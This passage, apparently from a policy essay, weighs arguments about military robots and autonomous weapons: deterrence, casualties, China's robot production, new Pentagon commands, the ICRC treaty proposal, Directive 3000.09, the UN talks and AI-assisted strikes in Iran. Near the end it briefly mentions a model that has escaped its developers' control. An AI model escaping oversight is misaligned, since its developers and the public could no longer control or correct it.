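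An important part of the case for building military robots faster is that they can cost much less than the weapons used to stop them. Suppose a defender has uncrewed explosive boats that cost $50,000 each, and an invading ship must fire a $1 million missile to stop each one. The invader then spends twenty times as much as the defender, even if every missile hits. Military planners call this comparison the cost exchange. A government can also station such boats where it would not want to risk a crew.

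Deterrence works only if the other side believes that enough machines will arrive and that they will keep working when jammed or hacked. Attacking can also cost less than defending. China makes many kinds of machine more cheaply than the United States does, so a contest to build large numbers of cheap machines may suit it better than a contest to build expensive submarines. Supporters of the race see this as a reason to build more factories, but it is also a reason to doubt that building faster would be enough.

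A more basic objection is that the Chinese planner cannot know that the boats are there only for defence. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. One state arms to feel safer, a second sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up with more weapons and no more security. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

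Robots often fail the second condition. An army can arm a supply vehicle overnight, and satellite photographs show how many vehicles it has but not what their software can do. The purpose of some designs is clearer. A short-range boat on Taiwan's coast threatens only ships that come near it, whereas a humanoid that clears buildings is most useful to an army entering a foreign city. A government that wanted to deter China without alarming it more than necessary would therefore buy many boats and few humanoids.

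Sobolik's own evidence illustrates the dilemma. He quotes a 2017 directive in which China's State Council observed that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security, and concluded that China had to take the initiative. Sobolik reads this as proof of China's ambition and urges Washington to do more. A Chinese official could likewise quote Sobolik's memo as proof of American ambition and urge Beijing to do more.

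Sobolik replies that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek security in the ordinary sense. China's 2015 security law defines national security partly as the absence of threats to the state's power to govern. Peter Mattis, who heads the Jamestown Foundation, a research group, argues that this unlimited definition pushes the party to eliminate threats before they emerge. If Mattis is right, American restraint would do little to reassure the party.

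This is plausible for Taiwan, which China claimed long before anyone built a military robot. But it also makes a rapid build-up more dangerous. A government that tries to prevent threats from emerging might attack before its rival's robots are ready, so the riskiest period could be after the United States had announced a robot force but before it had built one.

### Sparing soldiers, and making wars easier to start

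The argument about casualties is the easiest to accept because it doesn't depend on guesses about Beijing. When an army sends a robot to carry ammunition, clear a mine or drag a wounded soldier to safety, it risks losing a machine rather than the person it would otherwise have sent.

Foundation wants to extend this to assaults. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* describes Foundation's Phantom robots as designed to breach enemy sites and spare American lives. Pathak, interviewed by Koetsier in *Terminator?*, discusses using a robot as the "first body in" when a team storms a building. The first person through the door is the most likely to be shot, and a humanoid could use the same door and stairs as the soldiers behind it.

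However, other machines can already do part of this job, and an army that wants to save lives soon would do better to buy those than humanoids. Flournoy describes a training raid in which a soldier dropped a small AI-piloted Shield AI drone through an open window. It flew from room to room and sent video to the commander, so the team knew where the target was and which rooms held sleeping family members before anyone went in. Wheels and tracks are simpler than legs for carrying supplies. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* contrasts Foundation with ARX Robotics, which makes uncrewed ground vehicles for supply and reconnaissance and is scaling up production to 1,800 a year at a new British plant. Foundation has fallen far short of its own production targets, and no humanoid has yet fired a weapon in a conflict.

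The main objection is that robots could weaken a political restraint on starting wars. Voters and soldiers' families pressure governments when people die in a war, and leaders who expect that pressure may decide not to start one. They would expect less of it if their side lost mostly robots instead of soldiers.

Sobolik quotes a Chinese analyst who calls "the risk of personnel losses in the street fighting" on Taiwan the biggest obstacle to taking the island. He concludes that China may rely on humanoids for urban combat and that America must keep up. But if the analyst is right, the fear of casualties now helps protect Taiwan, and good enough robots would remove some of that protection. The argument that robots save soldiers' lives therefore conflicts with the argument that they deter war, because robots would also spare an invader's soldiers, and an invader who expects fewer deaths is harder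 to deter.

Supporters of military robots can answer that a country under attack did not choose the war and should not have to lose more people to discourage other governments from starting wars. They can add that for decades missiles and armed drones have let governments strike at little risk to their own troops. They are right about strikes, but occupying a city still takes soldiers, and ground robots might change that.

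Uncrewed machines sometimes make restraint easier, too. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. That decision would have been harder if a pilot had died.

The effect of robots on decisions to go to war is hard to measure, but an army already at war can count how many fewer drivers it loses by using them. This is a strong argument for supply and rescue robots. The case for robots that could storm or hold a city is weaker, because they would let a country invade while losing fewer of its own soldiers.

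### Precision

American diplomats have used the third argument to resist international rules. According to Duncan, US officials said at United Nations talks in 2026 that AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate", and one warned against stigmatising innovation when human judgment in war is often flawed.

A frightened soldier who sees a shape in a doorway may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so its operator or its software can wait, move closer and look again. It doesn't get tired or angry, and it can combine ordinary and thermal camera images. Pathak expects armed robots to protect civilians as well as friendly troops, and would reduce human involvement when a robot could save lives but has less than a minute to act.

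Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, points out to Duncan that the US military already relies on highly automated weapons, such as the Close-In Weapon System, a ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Horowitz expects commanders to use more advanced autonomous weapons only after they have decided to use force and obtained legal clearance, so a person would still be responsible, though for a decision made earlier.

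The ship's gun is a favourable case, however, because almost nothing approaching a warship at missile speed is civilian. In a street, deciding whom to shoot is the hard part, and good aim doesn't help with that. Ryan Gariepy, who founded Clearpath Robotics and had it join a campaign against autonomous weapons in 2014, told Duncan that AI systems "fail in unexpected ways". Flournoy, who supports faster adoption, warns that a model might misidentify targets and that an enemy could trick it into attacking a civilian vehicle.

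Armies may also use greater precision to strike more often. The US military has boasted that AI tools dramatically increased the pace of its strikes in Iran. If an army makes 100 strikes and 10 percent hit the wrong target, it makes ten mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but the army makes 1,000 strikes, it makes fifty mistakes.

Precision is therefore a good reason to develop better sensors and test them thoroughly, but not a good reason to hurry, since developers in a race soon come under pressure to cut testing short.

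### Whether rivals would hold back

Pathak answers people who refuse to arm robots by saying that nobody else shares their scruples: "China doesn't share that. Russia doesn't share it." Flournoy writes more cautiously that China "may not be bound by the same ethical constraints", particularly on fully autonomous weapons.

Sobolik provides the best evidence for the claim. Chinese forces took a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back to a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, and had used similar machines in exercises with four other countries the year before. Writers at Chinese military institutions argue that humanoid robots suit modern battlefields because so much fighting takes place in cities, and that they could draw fire away from soldiers. Researchers at the China Association for Science and Technology concede that a single humanoid's power in an attack is "very limited" but expect large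 groups to be far more effective.

This shows that China is interested in armed robots, but not that it has let them choose their own targets, since a soldier can steer a robot dog and fire its rifle by remote control. It also doesn't show what the United States should build in response. Jammers and cheap guns that shoot down drones might work better against a Chinese robot force than an American copy of it would.

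Sobolik compares the contest with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German nuclear research, and the United States eventually spent $2 billion on a bomb. By 1942, according to Sobolik, Hitler had withdrawn political support from the German project, so the Americans spent much of the race competing with a rival that had largely dropped out. But the Soviet Union took its first official steps towards a bomb that same year, and Sobolik argues that a Soviet monopoly would have been disastrous for Europe. The Americans may therefore have been right to continue even though they had misjudged Germany. Robots are easier to observe than a secret weapons laboratory, because companies sell them and armies show them off, so governments have less excuse for guessing how far ahead a rival is.

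### What the production figures measure

China has a large lead in making and installing robots. The research firm Omdia counted about 15,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (Chan, 2026). Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AgiBot, accounted for more than two thirds of them. The standard source for factory robots is the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's international association, which gives the 2025 figures in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

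| What is counted | Year | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | 2025 | More than 5,000 each by Unitree and AgiBot | A few hundred or fewer each by companies such as Tesla and Figure AI | Omdia, in Chan |
| Estimated share of the world humanoid market | 2026 report | About 85% | No figure | Chan |
| New industrial robots installed in factories | 2025 | 354,000 (59% of the world total) | Almost 38,500 (about 6%) | International Federation of Robotics |
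| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2026 report | 166 | 307 | International Federation of Robotics |

The last row contradicts a common claim, made by Sobolik and by Casado and Neuberger, that China overtook the United States in 2021 in the number of robots relative to workers or population. The discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of a manufacturing worker. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number of robots in Chinese factories at around 2 million. At 166 robots per 10,000 workers, that would imply about 120 million workers. A much smaller estimate of the workforce would put China ahead. China has far more industrial robots in total, but its factories may rely on people more than American factories do.

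None of these figures includes military robots. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 of China's new robots, carmakers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700. Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a floor and cannot be used in combat.

Factory robots can help make machines that fight. Electronics and machinery plants build motors, batteries, circuit boards and vehicle frames, which an army needs in huge numbers if it loses thousands of machines a month. A country's stock of factory robots is therefore some indication of how long it could keep replacing its losses, as Bauschard argued about industry in general. It is a much weaker indication of how well the country's army would fight in the first week.

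Performances by humanoid robots are even weaker evidence. Kumar's *US flags China's humanoid robot surge. Why is Washington worried?* summarises testimony in which executives of Scale AI and Boston Dynamics warned a House subcommittee about a televised Lunar New Year gala where Unitree's robots performed martial arts and backflips. Industry executives at the hearing also asked for limits on federal purchases of certain Chinese robots, which would help American companies win those sales. Sobolik finds it revealing that an American robot danced while a Chinese one boxed.

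A backflip shows that a robot has strong motors and a very good balance controller. But the robots had rehearsed on a flat stage, and nobody was jamming their signals or hiding from them. Dancing and boxing don't show whether a robot can find its way through rubble, open a stuck door or tell a soldier from a civilian.

The executives have better evidence for their claims about the pace of change. In April 2025, fewer than 30 percent of the humanoids that entered a half-marathon in Beijing finished it, and they needed several battery changes. Less than a year later, Chinese machines were turning somersaults on television. Companies can adapt hardware they develop for factories to military work, so a country that improves civilian robots this quickly could soon have better military ones, provided the robots' perception and hands improve as well.

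### The data flywheel

Casado and Neuberger worry less about today's lead than about its tendency to grow. Robot models are short of training data, which robots at work can supply. Once a company has sold robots to factories, the robots' cameras and joint sensors record what happens as they pick up a cable, drop it and try again. The company trains its next model on these recordings. The improved robots can do more jobs, so more factories buy them, and the larger fleet produces more recordings. Engineers call this loop a data flywheel.

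A company with more robots at work can quickly build a lead in training data. If 5,000 robots each record four useful hours a day on 250 days a year, their maker gets 5 million hours of data, while a competitor with 300 robots gets 300,000. Casado and Neuberger fear that China's advantage could become "virtually insurmountable". They argue that Chinese factories, full of cameras and fast wireless links, give robots an enormous variety of tasks to learn from, and that low prices also help. Unitree was selling a humanoid for $5,900 in 2025.

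A company with few customers has to arrange the experience its robots learn from itself. Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a reprint of a BBC feature, begins with Foundation's Phantom, a faceless black robot, playing with children's coloured blocks. "We need data from it just interacting with its environment", Pathak said.

But the loop has several weak points. The maker can learn from its robots only if their owners share the recordings. A welding arm that repeats the same seam a thousand times a day produces a lot of data but almost nothing new, so China's 2 million industrial robots add far less to the loop than one might expect from their number. Customers also have to want more robots because the last ones worked. And what a robot learns on a clean factory floor may not help it much in a muddy trench.

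Because of that last problem, military robots may need their own data flywheel, fed by recordings from the conditions in which an army expects to fight. China's factories give it no direct advantage in gathering this data, though they could help it build more of the machines that collect it.

The flywheel supports the race argument in one respect. It depends on deployed robots, so it would continue even if American companies slowed their development of frontier models. The United States would then be slowing down where it leads, including in AI computing power, while China continued to gain where the United States is behind. But no pacing proposal stops American companies from selling robots or American soldiers from using them, so the United States could develop frontier models more slowly while deploying robots faster. Casado and Neuberger propose fewer permits and a joint supply chain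 with Germany, Japan and South Korea, neither of which requires faster development of frontier models.

### What the US government is doing

The Trump administration has largely adopted the race view. Duncan reports that in a 2026 national security memorandum, the president ordered officials to take account of rapidly improving AI and blamed his predecessors for making the technology too hard for troops to obtain. The Pentagon is rewriting a Biden-era policy on autonomous weapons. A Senate committee rejected the strictest limits that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed for the annual defence bill. It told the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force. The July ban on new foreign models of humanoid and quadruped robots also fits this view.

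The largest change is organisational. On September 30, the day after AI executives signed the White House safety accord, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a type of command that directs forces from several services in one region or for one function (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army has begun with an October 1 memo ordering the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

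The team that is setting up the joint command calls its work Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule that its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued on November 30:

- by December 4, 2026, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by December 31, consult Congress about powers to buy equipment and to act in some ways like a separate service;
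- by January 7, 2027, nominate a commander;
- by October 1, 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The mission they describe closely follows the deterrence argument: build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed machines, keep adapting them, and win "the cost exchange".

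Hegseth chose the project's name because English longbows defeated heavily armoured French troops at Agincourt in 1415, much as he expects cheap drones to defeat expensive older weapons. Vincent notes that France still won the war, in about 1453. By then the French had become very good with cannon. An advantage from a cheap new weapon lasts only until the other side copies or counters it, and China is unusually well equipped to copy cheap machines.

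The command could also buy many robots without giving them much autonomy. A large fleet of supply vehicles and remotely steered boats would fit its mission. Whether it also fields machines that select and attack targets on their own will depend on the weapons policy the Pentagon is rewriting and on the final wording of the defence bill.

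## The case for limiting autonomous weapons rather than AI development

Many diplomats, lawyers and campaigners want governments to limit what machines may do with weapons, however fast AI develops. Under such limits, an army could use the newest model to plan supply runs or search for wounded soldiers, but could not let it decide whom to shoot. This has a practical advantage over pacing AI development, because nobody has to predict how capable next year's models will be. The limits would also cover machines that do exactly what an army tells them, which the White House accord does not.

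### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits how armies may fight. Three of its rules apply to every attack, whatever the weapon.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. A robot would therefore have to do more than detect a person with a rifle, because that person might be a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier about to surrender.

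Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander might lawfully destroy an ammunition truck on an empty road, but not the same truck parked beside a clinic. Whether the attack is lawful also depends on how much the truck matters to the battle, which a robotic vehicle's camera cannot show.

The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and times that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if they turn out to be wrong. With an autonomous weapon, hours can pass between the check and the shot. Suppose an officer finds a valley empty at six in the morning and activates an armed THeMIS there. If refugees walk in at eleven, the check is five hours old, and only someone still watching can stop the vehicle from firing.

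These duties fall on states and people, since a machine cannot stand trial. A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, whatever weapon they used. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge. If the THeMIS mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the officer may honestly have expected it to work, and the engineer who trained the model may not have known where it would be used, which leaves what lawyers call a responsibility gap.

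The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it notes that government experts agreed in 2023 that complying with all three rules requires control over autonomous weapons. But the rules do not specify how long before a shot a person may make the decision, or how closely someone must watch the machine afterwards, and supporters of a treaty want to settle both questions.

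### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has urged governments to agree on limits since 2015. The version that the ICRC (2026) put forward in March would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only within limits on:

- the types of target;
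- how long the weapon operates, over how large an area and on what scale;
- the situation, which must be one without civilians or civilian objects;
- supervision, so that people can intervene and switch the weapon off in time, or so that it destroys or disables itself where necessary.

An ICRC working paper from August 2026 narrows the permitted targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, which qualify regardless of who is inside. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, and a machine would have to infer that use from people's behavior.

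Applied to a tracked vehicle such as the THeMIS, the proposal would work roughly like this:

| What the vehicle does | Result under the ICRC proposal |
|---|---|
| Finds its own way to a trench with water | No limit, since it is not a weapon |
| Carries a gun that a soldier aims and fires remotely | Outside the proposal, though the ordinary law of war applies |
| Selects and fires at tanks for a few hours in an evacuated valley, while a soldier can switch it off | Allowed |
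| Does the same in a town where people still live | Forbidden |
| Selects and fires at people | Banned everywhere |
| Selects and fires at tanks, using a model whose choices its makers cannot predict or explain | Banned everywhere |

The ban on targeting people rests partly on the ethical argument that such weapons replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes" (ICRC, 2022). The practical argument is that tanks look alike and so are easier to recognize, while telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on small signs that people themselves misread. A weapon aimed at people would also have to recognize surrender more often than one aimed at tanks.

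The proposal would barely affect the ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles. It would most restrict the humanoid robots that Foundation wants to send into buildings, if they chose whom to shoot, because nearly all targets inside a building are people. It would also rule out some uses that are easy to sympathise with. For example, outnumbered soldiers could not let a machine guarding their trench at night fire at attacking infantry by itself, even in a place civilians had left a year earlier.

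### Directive 3000.09

The United States already has its own policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Better known as Directive 3000.09, it replaced a 2012 version. It uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons as those that can choose and attack targets without further human input once activated. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must follow the law of war and the weapon's own safety rules.

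Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles and do not select people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy neither contained the phrase nor banned autonomous weapons. The revision kept that approach. An officer who sends fifty drones to destroy every tank in a district could therefore argue that deciding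 to launch them was an appropriate level of judgment.

The directive's strength depends on how strictly officials apply it, which outsiders can hardly tell. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 update, an official said that the process had begun but that the details were classified (DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Because the directive is only a policy, a later administration can also rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

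CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a memorandum of June 5, 2026, in which President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security discussed the update as pending. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version remains the one to judge.

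CSIS wants the update to cover more than drones and missiles. Software in a command post can combine reports from hundreds of sensors, choose targets and assign a drone to each. CSIS argues that if the software does this without a person, it selects and engages targets as the directive describes, and should count as an autonomous weapon even though it has no body. Including such software would matter a great deal for frontier models, which could direct many robots from a data centre.

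### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. This treaty has 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

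The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and a conference from November 16 to 20 had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty that year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

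The conference went badly from the start. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed a binding protocol by 2028, but delegates then spent the rest of the week weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the changes. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever one thinks of the cause:

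| When | What the draft mandate contained |
|---|---|
| October 23 | Negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, to be complete by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, November 19 | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
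| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

On November 21, delegates at the UN talks agreed that by 2028 they would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but left open whether it would be binding and what it would forbid. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press that this was a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could call the glass half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty.

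The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, while about 100 states support them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Russia was the most open opponent, and delegates heard that its negotiators had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States would rather leave controls to each state under existing humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that American diplomats had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

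The supporters include countries with large arms industries, such as France, Germany and Italy, which were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. They could now negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Without the veto they could write a stronger treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join either of those earlier treaties. A new treaty would do little to protect Ukrainian towns from Russian drones, though it might still influence what American allies buy and which weapons they let American forces keep on their territory.

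### China's position and the Trump–Xi understanding

China has at times supported some kind of ban, but Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes its position as strategically ambiguous. At a summit in Spain in early 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a declaration on responsible military AI, but China and the United States refused.

Definitions explain part of the ambiguity. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including killing without human intervention at any stage, being impossible to switch off, and learning to do things that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A government could support a ban on it and still build drones that pick out and attack people, as long as someone could recall them.

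In July 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident, which would bring legal charges and moral condemnation. The writers called for research into the ethics and law of using such machines. They wanted designers to ensure that the robots obey and protect humans, and that people can promptly restrict or suspend the robots' use of force. They also noted that a humanoid soldier would break the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids robots to injure humans.

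The article counts against Pathak's claim that China does not share American scruples about arming robots. At least some Chinese officers worry about the same failures as Western critics do, and wrote about them for soldiers. But one article does not establish Chinese policy, and Chinese troops had taken a robot dog with a rifle to an exercise the year before it was published.

The two governments came closest to a common position in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

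Voice of America found in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on human control. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control". By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its published summary of the meeting.

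Even if Bessent's account is exact, "involved" sets a weak requirement, because a soldier who switches on a swarm and then stops supervising it has been involved. Without a written text, neither government can point to a specific term the other has broken, though officials could still use the understanding as a starting point for something more precise.

### Certifying a robot that changes with each update

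Most weapon rules are based on the assumption that reviewers can test a weapon and then trust it to keep behaving the same way. General AI models fit this assumption badly, for several reasons identified in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). AI models can be brittle, meaning that they perform much worse in conditions that differ from their training, sometimes in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Their performance can also drift after deployment. Because people cannot fully inspect how a model reaches a decision, both problems may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

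In one example, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Training the model on more landscapes might not solve this if developers test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment would fit the model more closely to Europe, and its performance in the tropics could suffer even though its training data included the tropics.

Testing also takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a machine chooses a wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 decisions in a row without a mistake. They have to start again after any update that could have changed the machine's behaviour. Updates every two weeks would require about 78,000 flawless decisions a year, and the results would still apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Simulation makes that many trials practical but is less realistic.

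Directive 3000.09 requires developers to retest a weapon whenever they change it after it has passed its operational tests, to make sure that the change has not damaged critical safety features. With ordinary software, engineers can often see which part of the program they have altered and concentrate on that. But retraining a neural network alters millions or billions of numbers at once, and nobody can list the behaviours that stayed the same. If the planner runs in a distant data centre, its developer could change how a robot behaves without anyone touching the robot.

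Reviewers cannot honestly certify a general model that receives regular updates and may choose targets wherever an army sends it. They can certify a narrower system, in which the army freezes one version of a small recognition model, tests it against particular vehicles in a particular region, and puts a separate, simple program between the model and the trigger. That program would block every shot outside a marked area or after a set time. Engineers could check it thoroughly because it would contain no learned model, and it would keep working however the model behaved.

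The ICRC's limits on area and duration suit this design well. Its ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because governments would have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be. Depending on the standard they chose, the ban might cover every weapon that a large neural network aims, or no weapons at all.

Freezing a model also has a military disadvantage. An enemy who learns that the model fails to recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting will cover its tanks with it. The army would then want a new version within days, and its reviewers would have to choose between keeping a weapon that no longer works and approving one they have barely tested.

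Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any military system that contributes to decisions about lethal force and depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentification or drift. They think these criteria, rather than the label "autonomous", should decide which machines get close scrutiny. A system that only advises a commander would qualify, even if a person approves every strike. Old weapons that follow simple, predictable rules would not, such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1980s that homes in on radar signals.

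### One person, many strikes

The value of requiring a person to approve each attack depends on what that person knows and how much time they have. According to CSIS, a typical strike with a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Each of them can notice a mistake. Armies want one person to supervise many drones instead, because they cannot train enough pilots for the hundreds of thousands of drones they use.

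Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If five officers were on duty at any moment and divided the approvals equally, each would have had about seven minutes per target. That might be enough time to confirm that a target is a missile launcher, but it is very little time to find out whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in an old file.

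One American strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, though Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on such uses. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

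It is not publicly known whether an AI model proposed the school as a target, ranked it, summarised an out-of-date file about it, or had nothing to do with it, so the strike cannot serve as proof that AI chose the wrong building. It is also an awkward case for the campaign against autonomous weapons. There was already a duty to check the target, and if a person approved the strike, as Amodei's description implies, then no autonomous weapon was involved in the usual sense and a ban on such weapons would not have prevented the deaths.

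Rules could make approval more than a formality by setting a minimum time for each decision, capping the number of attacks one person may approve in an hour, and requiring the officer to see the original images and their dates as well as the software's recommendation. Investigators could later check the records to learn whether anyone had examined the evidence. Such rules would also cover AI that only recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09's definition of autonomous weapons does not.

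Commanders would object that this wastes the speed they bought the software for. CSIS argues that human operators cannot keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions in future wars, and wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now. The objection is convincing for missile defence, where a delay of seconds can sink a ship, but much weaker for strikes on buildings, which do not move. A rule could therefore allow fast decisions against incoming weapons and require slow ones wherever people might live, which is close to what the ICRC proposes.

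### Limiting weapons while AI keeps improving

The main objection to this approach is that it lets the underlying capability keep growing. Even if every major power signed the ICRC's treaty tomorrow, companies would go on training models to recognise people, follow them through crowds and coordinate fleets of machines, because warehouses, farms and rescue services all have uses for such models. An army could keep thousands of remotely operated vehicles that complied with the treaty and would pass inspection the day before a war, then on the first night load software that picks its own targets.

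Supporters can reply that governments often ban a use without banning the technology. Factories make chlorine, though treaties forbid armies to use it as a weapon. Armies kept using lasers to measure distance and guide bombs after a 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind, and blinding soldiers did not become a normal way of fighting. A ban affects what armies order, what they practise and what officers believe they may do. A force that has never trained with machines that choose human targets would risk shooting its own soldiers if it suddenly started using them.

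The comparison with lasers makes limiting autonomous weapons look somewhat easier than it would be, because blinding an enemy was never very useful. A drone that can keep pursuing targets after the enemy jams its signal is extremely useful, and armies in Ukraine have strong reasons to want it. The chlorine ban has also failed at times. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international inspectors later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns. The ban gave governments grounds to punish Syria, but it did not protect the people living in those towns.

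Neither a weapons rule nor limits on AI development would remove the ability to build autonomous weapons, since a cheap drone needs only a small model to find and attack people. But a weapons rule would at least forbid armies to use models that way.

Rules on autonomous weapons depend on people who take orders and can be punished. They offer very little protection against someone who hijacks a fleet of delivery robots, and none against a model that has escaped its developers' control, because a treaty cannot bind the model.

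## The case for limiting frontier models alone, and what that would do to robots

Limits on training, unlike rules on weapons, can keep companies from building a dangerous model before they know how to control it. Most people who want those limits leave robots out, usually without giving a reason.

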